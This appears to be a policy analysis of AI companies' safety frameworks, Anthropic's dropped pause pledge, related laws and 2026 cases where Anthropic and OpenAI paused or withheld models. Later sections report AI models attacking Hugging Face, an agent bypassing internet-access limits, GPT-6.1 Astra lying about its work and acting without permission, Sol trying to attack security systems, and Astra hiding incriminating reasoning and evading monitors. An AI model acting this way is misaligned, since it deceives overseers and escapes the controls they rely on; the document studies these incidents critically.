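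Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which became broader in 2024. As GovAI explains, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding.

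| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to the footnote | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Required levels, though Anthropic never fully defined the higher ones | Company plans, with separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
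| AI that automates AI research | A model able to replace an entry-level researcher requires a written case that the risks are acceptable | No such requirement; the one threshold is a model that could double the pace of progress |
| Safety goals | Whatever would keep the risk acceptable | A public roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals, none of them binding |

Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and it didn't weaken any safeguard already in use, but it did weaken its promises about later, more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that any developer whose model could help a well-resourced team create new biological weapons should have security strong enough to resist such a team. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, and some advice for policymakers.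 The blogger thezvi points out, in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that if the recommendations are what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

The new risk reports partly make up for this. Anthropic has to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead partly because of those models, it also has to compare itself with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and list what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. GovAI welcomes the reports but doubts that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report would cause as much alarm as a pause.

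Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Karnofsky says the company didn't require reviews sooner because it had little experience of them, and because impartial reviewers are hard to find when so many of its staff are friends with safety researchers or might donate to their organisations. GovAI replies that until a review is required, Anthropic is assessing its own work.

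A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

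If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise a delay.

GovAI notes that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones, which it strengthens if its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay when it can't tell what its rivals are doing, and this is hard to tell because developers keep their unreleased models secret. Karnofsky expects these clauses to do little good or harm.

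### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the danger to the public depends more on what all developers do than on any one company's models. In its view, if it paused, others would carry on and the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research that matters.

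Each step is plausible, but the argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company may well become irrelevant if it stops for two years, but probably not if it stops for six weeks. The argument also assumes that rivals won't respond by becoming more cautious. Karnofsky thinks some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act.

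Karnofsky responds that a company will probably lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. Pausing during that period would look like a false alarm and might help competitors raise money. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough to promise a pause now. He is arguing only against a commitment to pause, so Anthropic could still choose to pause.

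Anthropic also argues that it couldn't specify or achieve the safeguards for distant thresholds. Its higher levels seemed to require protection against governments. It cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves some credit for refusing to do so.

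But the pledge was meant for exactly this situation, in which the models are ready and the safeguards aren't. An impossible safeguard is a reason to abandon the pledge only if pausing would be pointless, so this argument depends on the one about competition.

Karnofsky's other argument, that rigid rules distort a company's work, doesn't depend on competition. He cites the misdirected security work and the pressure to find that models fell short of thresholds, and adds that staff couldn't have followed both a plan listing whatever would make the risk very low and a plan listing what they could actually achieve. He also thinks an honest risk report is easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't shut down the company's main business.

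This is probably the best reason for the change, although it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pledge. The pressure arises because the company decides whether to make a finding that would hurt it. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let outsiders decide. That would have been a much bigger sacrifice, and it would have been difficult because impartial reviewers are scarce.

### What critics think was lost

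Thezvi's main complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies to cooperate with each other and with governments in future. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had published the exception, but concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. An exception published in a footnote doesn't cancel a promise that people reasonably took from the main text, and the right to change the policy is little comfort to someone who joined Anthropic because they expected it to stop when its safeguards fell behind.

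Critics also complain that a promise was never binding if the company drops it once it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky nearly agrees. He doesn't believe any leading developer would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and he thinks a company that made such a promise for appearances would abandon it as soon as it mattered. If he is right, nobody should have counted on the old pledge to stop a dangerous model. The pledge may still have helped get safeguards built while the burden was manageable, as seems to have happened with ASL-3.

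Some sceptics had predicted this long before version 3.0, arguing that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic wouldn't pause to wait for good enough safeguards. GovAI's researchers also thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why the change worried them less than it did others. The sceptics deserve credit for the prediction, but it also means that people who already doubted the pledge lost less when Anthropic dropped it.

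GovAI weighed three choices for Anthropic's pledge to pause. Anthropic could keep the pledge and honour it, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would give it a reason to call its contribution to the risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could admit that it wouldn't pause and offer something else. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer this last choice. They still wanted Anthropic to commit to more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the reports, and thought Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation if it believed that only regulation could solve the problem.

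### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic changed the new policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. The old threshold was a model that could "significantly help" a capable team cause far more harm than COVID-19. The new one is a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires more of the model but includes less destructive weapons, so it is hard to say whether it is stricter.

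By version 3.4 of 8 July, the company had also defined its threshold for automated AI research. A developer reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate, for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, in one year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily be enough to reach the threshold.

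In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold for automated research, though it wasn't certain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Anthropic's two statements are consistent because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

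This threshold is close to one in the old policy, which according to Karnofsky would have required a pause or slowdown once a model crossed it. Anthropic dropped the pledge eight and a half months before announcing that it had met the related threshold. Under the old wording, it might still have been able to continue without pausing or slowing down for a while in November, because no existing model had clearly crossed the threshold.

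Critics can reasonably take this as evidence that the pledge disappeared shortly before it would have become expensive. But the episode also supports Karnofsky's view that companies find it easier to be honest when the consequences are milder. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of models it had not yet built, although the evidence about its existing models would have allowed it to wait. It might have announced this later if doing so had obliged it to stop training. METR's review and the duty to be frank with investors before selling shares could also explain the announcement, so the episode is weak evidence for Karnofsky's view.

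The company then slowed down a little, though no rule required it. On 30 November its chief executive announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Anthropic evidently thinks a short delay by one company can be worthwhile, which makes it harder to argue that it couldn't have promised any delay.

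### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI added a similar exception to its commitments in April 2025, which applies if rivals release dangerous systems. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

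These clauses make sense for one company at a time, but together they could let the least careful company lower everyone's standards without persuading anyone that lower standards are safe. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise, it could drop to 60% and still be more protective than its rival, as the exception requires. A third developer with the same clause could then cite both companies to justify weakening its own filters.

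Such a clause does less damage if outsiders can check that the rival's model is as dangerous and its safeguards are worse. OpenAI's promise to announce any change would help, because the rival would have a strong incentive to dispute an unfair comparison.

### What the laws require

A law could solve the competition problem by holding every developer to the same minimum standard. Existing laws only partly do this, because they mostly require companies to write safety policies and report on them.

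| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, taking effect in 2027 | Voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Much the same | Signatories must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
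| Regular reports | With each new frontier model, plus summaries for the state, normally every quarter, of risks from models used inside the company | Developers must publish information about their safety protocols | A report to the AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
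| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California lets developers set their own thresholds. The EU Code goes further by requiring a signatory to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable and to proceed only if they are, although the signatory writes the criteria itself. Anthropic is a signatory, so it still has such a duty in Europe after dropping its general pledge to pause.

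Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would become a model for legislation, and to some extent it did. Karnofsky observes that much of the new law amounts to requiring companies to have such a policy. No law yet requires the ambitious safeguards that the policy's early versions promised for later models. He thinks legislators are much more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody does, because they worry about holding back the industry. If so, once one company shows that a practice is practical, the law may eventually require it of all of them, but promises that companies quietly drop are unlikely to become law. Edelman found a similar pattern among American employers, whose own procedures became the standard that judges applied to them.

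### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties because, it says, the Responsible Scaling Policy should concentrate on the worst risks instead of covering every obligation. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A document that covers only the risks in Anthropic's definition wouldn't satisfy California's law.

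Nathan Calvin of Encode, in a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces, objects that the compliance document is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says more bluntly that Anthropic writes one submission for the law and another "for real". If they are right, the state can fine Anthropic for breaking its weaker promises, but Anthropic can drop the stronger ones whenever its board agrees.

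Omitting internal use would be serious. Anthropic may use its most capable models internally for months before any customer can, and those models help build their successors. California requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, so a vague description might comply with the law while committing the company to very little.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a single document would probably have been weaker. If a company can be fined for missing any goal it publishes, its lawyers will tell it to publish only goals it is certain to reach, and it would drop the roadmap of ambitious goals first. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen made much the same argument about punishing aspirational talk. OpenAI's experience supports it, since a watchdog accused the company of breaking California's law by departing from its own framework. Under Anthropic's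 arrangement, a similar complaint about the Responsible Scaling Policy would presumably carry less legal weight.

California law also applies in part to the voluntary policy, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could risk breaking the law if it claimed in a risk report to have safeguards that don't exist, but it could still decide not to build them.

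The separation is therefore defensible, but only if the legal document has substantive content of its own. A simple check would be to list every promise in the voluntary policy that could delay a model or restrict its internal use, and look for each one in the compliance framework. Anthropic could publish this comparison itself and give a reason for each omission.

Amodei now says he wants stronger laws. He proposes that federal law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the pace of progress. He would let states go further in most areas, and he doesn't think complying with such a law should protect a company from lawsuits. Leaving companies open to lawsuits would prevent the problem Edelman found with employers. However, Calvin criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, saying it would have overridden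 significant parts of state law.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a shared standards body. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough, and that independent bodies could review them voluntarily until governments act. A shared body could make the competitor clauses more useful by giving each company better evidence about the others' safeguards. Its value will depend largely on whether it can reject a member's safety case and what happens if it does. Responsible Care operated without penalties, whereas the nuclear industry's INPO was backed by a regulator.

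### How to tell learning from erosion

Companies should revise their early policies because they wrote them knowing little about the models they would later build. Four tests can help distinguish a company that has learned something from one that is escaping a constraint. Anthropic's record is well suited to these tests because the company keeps old versions of its policies online.

| What Anthropic changed | Timing | Direction | Notice | What replaced it |
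|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to define its fourth safety level before reaching the third | 2024, months before it reached the third | Looser | In a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in the main list of changes | General thresholds, without the promised warning tests |
| Protection of model weights from sophisticated insiders | May 2025, the month it had to meet the standard | Looser | Listed when it took effect | Nothing |
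| Case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | February 2026, two weeks after it called ruling this out "increasingly difficult" | Looser | Published on the day it took effect | A higher threshold, and risk reports that may cover some of the same ground |
| Pledge to pause | February 2026, eight and a half months before it announced meeting a related threshold | Looser | Published on the day it took effect, with long explanations | Roadmap, risk reports and the competitor clauses |
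| The trust's powers over outside review | April 2026 | Stricter | Listed when it took effect | Added to existing powers |

A company that keeps loosening its thresholds just before its models reach them is probably avoiding them. Anthropic does poorly on this test, especially on its entry-level researcher threshold. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year by then, and when models improve this quickly, almost any slow revision will finish shortly before they reach some threshold. Dated drafts would show whether the change was already in the text before the models came close.

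New evidence should sometimes show that a danger is greater than the company thought, so some changes should make its policy stricter. If nearly all the important changes loosen the policy, either the first version was far too strict or something other than evidence is driving them. Anthropic's stricter changes have mostly concerned reporting and oversight, while the looser ones have concerned what it must do before it can proceed. That pattern fits the view that it is protecting its freedom to make strategic decisions, but it also fits Karnofsky's view that the early promises were badly designed.

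Early notice of a change gives staff and outsiders a chance to object. Anthropic was far more open about dropping the pledge than about dropping its promise to define the fourth level. The second change drew attention mainly because Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported it. When asked, the company called the 2023 policy "outdated". Its record has improved since, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy. But announcing a change on the day it takes effect isn't really consultation. Except in emergencies, a company could publish each proposed change two months ahead, with the evidence that prompted it.

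A rule that replaces an earlier commitment should be able to make the company do something it would rather not do. Most of what replaced Anthropic's pause pledge requires the company to explain itself, which is uncomfortable but needn't delay anything. The main exception is the promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. Anthropic came close to satisfying half of that condition in November, when it announced that it expected models that would meet the threshold. The other half is whether any competitor is near, and Anthropic could now publish its view on that and the evidence it would accept.

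## Cases in which companies paused training or withheld a model

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both made sacrifices for what they described as safety reasons. Anthropic withheld a model from the general public in April, soon after dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI paused training twice, delayed one model and shelved another.

| When (2026) | Decision | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Its hacking ability |
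| After an incident in July | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks | Securing its training systems after its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that falls below a new security standard | It can't rule out Critical hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | New safety and security requirements |
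| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, classified as Critical | It judges the safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around limits on internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and acting without permission |

All of these decisions affected the two companies' strategy, not only their documents and working practice. The companies' safety frameworks explain some of the decisions much better than others.

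### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

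Anthropic attributed its decision to a leap in hacking ability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is unlikely to have caused the decision, because the policy no longer included a pledge to pause and its remaining thresholds mainly concerned weapons and automated research.

Anthropic seems to have been worried about misuse. In June it released a safer version of the model, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, described that release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Access therefore widened when new safeguards arrived, and concern about safety explains that timing better than a shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity.

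The restriction changed who could use the model and presumably cost Anthropic about two months of sales, but only weak evidence links it to the framework. The case also makes later ones harder to interpret, because if Anthropic could withhold a model without a rule requiring it to, OpenAI might have done the same.

### Models the government held back

Three days after Anthropic's June launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both episodes. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order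 disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Withholding these two models should not count as evidence for voluntary commitments, because in both cases the company's access decisions changed a great deal for reasons unrelated to its safety framework.

Officials had less obvious influence on OpenAI's slowdown in August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. This is evidence against a secret order, but OpenAI may still have been anticipating one. That same week, the administration briefed selected companies on its plans for evaluating models before release, without settling how long a review would take or who would carry it out. While those plans are unsettled, a company facing review has a good reason to show that it can restrain itself.

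### OpenAI's three slowdowns in August

OpenAI slowed down in three ways that summer, and they are easy to confuse because the company explained them at about the same time.

The earliest pause followed the July incident. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company did this after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, eleven days after its first announcement about Astra, but its staff had told a security conference that they were "consciously slowing down research" days before the company reached its conclusion about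 Astra. The framework's Critical threshold therefore probably had little to do with this pause.

The second slowdown is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a framework changed a decision. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day, citing the framework, and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls. According to Axios, the framework required slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

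The July incident could also explain this pause, since it had made everyone at OpenAI more worried about hacking. But Astra was not involved in the incident, and OpenAI treated it differently from the model that was. OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that used tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had classified as High. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. This is close to the most useful comparison available, which is between models on either side of a threshold. However, Astra was much better at hacking than Sol, so a cautious company might have been stricter with it even without a threshold. OpenAI also applied its strictest security to other work related to hacking.

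The third slowdown affected OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. The company held the run back until new requirements were in place and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slower pace to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, so the framework was at most part of the reason.

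The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also said its new measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. This is weak evidence, because a company would rather be seen acting on principle than reacting to an accident. Political pressure is another possible cause. TechSpot reports that Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down, just over a week before the 18 August statement. By then OpenAI had paused some training because of the July incident, and it had announced the Astra pause at about the time of the threat or before it.

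A strict reader of OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical might have expected it to stop all work on Astra, but OpenAI continued the work that met the new security standard. It could argue that in August it had only been unable to rule out Critical, and that the safeguards existed by the time it made the classification on 1 September. A critic could reply that doubt should have been enough for a full halt. But the promise was meant to prevent development without safeguards, and OpenAI seems to have taken that purpose seriously.

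### GPT-6 Astra ships as a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical classification. It had announced the classification only two days earlier, so outsiders had almost no time before the release to dispute the company's view that the safeguards were good enough.

Solid evidence supported the classification. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known software flaws. Because the answers to such a benchmark may be in a model's training data, staff built another from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and an operating system.

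According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first, and a select group of others would follow before general release. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. These limits are decisions about products and customers, and the framework probably influenced them, since OpenAI had to argue that releasing a Critical model would not create a serious risk of severe harm.

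It is less certain that they reduced the risk itself. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But each failure could be more dangerous, because Astra is more capable at hacking.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test after the July incident and had trained Astra with particular attention to staying within its authority. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses a weakness in one of the safeguards that justified the release, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Astra had more control than Sol over this reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating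 in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

### What the August delays cost

OpenAI has not said how much the slowdown cost, only that the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, as it wrote on 18 August. It had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders don't know exactly how late the model was. The Critical finding delayed the release by at most four weeks, because OpenAI reached that finding on 6 August and released the model on 3 September.

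A four-week delay can be expensive for a company growing as fast as OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The annual rate therefore rose by roughly half a billion dollars a week. If the delay pushed all of OpenAI's growth back by four weeks, the company would earn about $2 billion less over the following year. The true figure is probably lower, since GPT-5.6 was still attracting customers. But Anthropic was growing even faster, and some customers who chose Anthropic in August may not have returned to OpenAI.

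Monitoring adds ongoing overhead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this overhead, about 20%, to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, but that overstates it because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything a cluster does. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, and warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If OpenAI only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen a measure that annoyed its customers less.

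Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during the slowdown. When staff began moving paused work into the more secure systems, they moved safety and alignment research first.

### A second pause, after a smaller incident

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. The company called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI was worried because this was the first such incident since it had strengthened its security.

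OpenAI explained the pause by referring to its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe. It rested on two assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption turned out to be false, OpenAI stopped work that depended on it. This is how a safety case is supposed to work, and because the incident was so small, the pause would be hard to explain as a show of compliance. But OpenAI cited a failed assumption rather than a capability threshold, so the pause is only weak evidence that the written Preparedness Framework influenced the decision.

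The incident also exposed a gap between OpenAI's policy and its practice. In August the company had said that staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September the run failed to stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The rule was only weeks old, and the delay looks more like disorganization than insincerity.

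OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an eleven-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which staff then closed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity after a broader review of what agents had done since July. The pause therefore changed working practice as well as the training schedule, and may have prevented a worse incident.

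The pause may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September, heavy demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If the company could move computing power from training to customers, a pause would have eased the shortage. That might explain why OpenAI could tolerate a pause, though it can't explain the timing.

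### Whether GPT-6.1 Astra was unsafe or just a bad product

A day after the news of the second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said this model wasn't one of those involved in the pause. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it would also go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

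Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. In thezvi's summary, his explanation was that the model wouldn't have been good for users. Altman and Jain can both be right, because an assistant that lies about its work is a safety problem and also a product few people would pay for. When the same defect affects both safety and the product, the decision can't show which one the company cared about.

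Some of the evidence suggests that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons rather than commercial ones. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so it doesn't sound as if the model had simply failed to get better. OpenAI also hoped to use the same base model for further training, which suggests that it was happy with the underlying ability. The best evidence would come from customer trials. If customers preferred GPT-6.1 Astra despite its faults and OpenAI still withheld it, the commercial explanation would be hard to defend.

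OpenAI's sacrifice was real but limited. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But thezvi thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 already had a clear edge, so OpenAI was giving up its best chance to catch up in October.

OpenAI also had legal and financial reasons to be careful. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Releasing a model that had proved more deceptive than the last in the company's own tests would have helped the attorney general's case.

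OpenAI later attributed the shelving to its safety standards, but at the time Jain cited a bar for alignment rather than a threshold in the framework. The case is good evidence that safety staff could affect a launch date in September 2026, but only weak evidence that the published framework did. Altman's phrase "normal course" needn't weaken the case as evidence of a shift in strategy, because routinely holding back models like this one would be a bigger change for OpenAI than a single pause.

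### Decisions that ran ahead of the framework

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the framework. Much of it dated from 2023, when the company was mainly concerned with what customers might do with a finished model. In July the danger had come from models being tested inside the company. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor all training and use of models with tools.

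OpenAI therefore did several things in the summer that the framework didn't clearly require, such as pausing the training of models it hadn't classified as Critical. Something else must have prompted these actions, most obviously the July incident. The framework may still have helped indirectly, because the company already had thresholds, a procedure for classifying models and staff who were used to arguing about them, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that OpenAI paused because it had promised to.

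Days after a model may have reached the highest threshold in its framework, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. It had already made its practice stricter, so the timing is less suspicious than it would normally be. The new text will be more informative than the announcement, because it could make the summer's emergency measures permanent or make the next Critical model easier to develop.

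The company's September guidelines on safety cases suggest where it was heading. According to thezvi, they call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for an exercise in which staff raise objections by imagining how a run could go wrong. They also call for being able to pause a run and return to an earlier version of the model. thezvi would like the board and ordinary technical staff to also have a veto, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

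OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff at the same time. The Financial Times reported that the company broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July as part of a "streamlining process" before its share sale, which OpenAI denied. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected Engadget's story to say that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added OpenAI's denial. Both sides agree that separate specialists now cover each subject, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team.

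If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI flagged Astra as possibly Critical about a week after dissolving the group responsible for such findings. TNW notes that the company hasn't said who made the August decision. The finding may show that the new arrangement works, or it may have relied on tests and habits left by the old team. The next few classifications will be better evidence of whether the new arrangement works. The specialists now report to Jain, who also gave the public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so the person in charge of this work seems to have some influence over launches.

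### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI's rivals didn't stop when it did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration, and Constellation Research thought OpenAI's releases had already fallen behind its competitors'. News emerged on 11 September that Altman had told staff he might seek a voluntary pause with other leading developers, but Siddiqui reports that agreement would be difficult. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly supported slower development that month.

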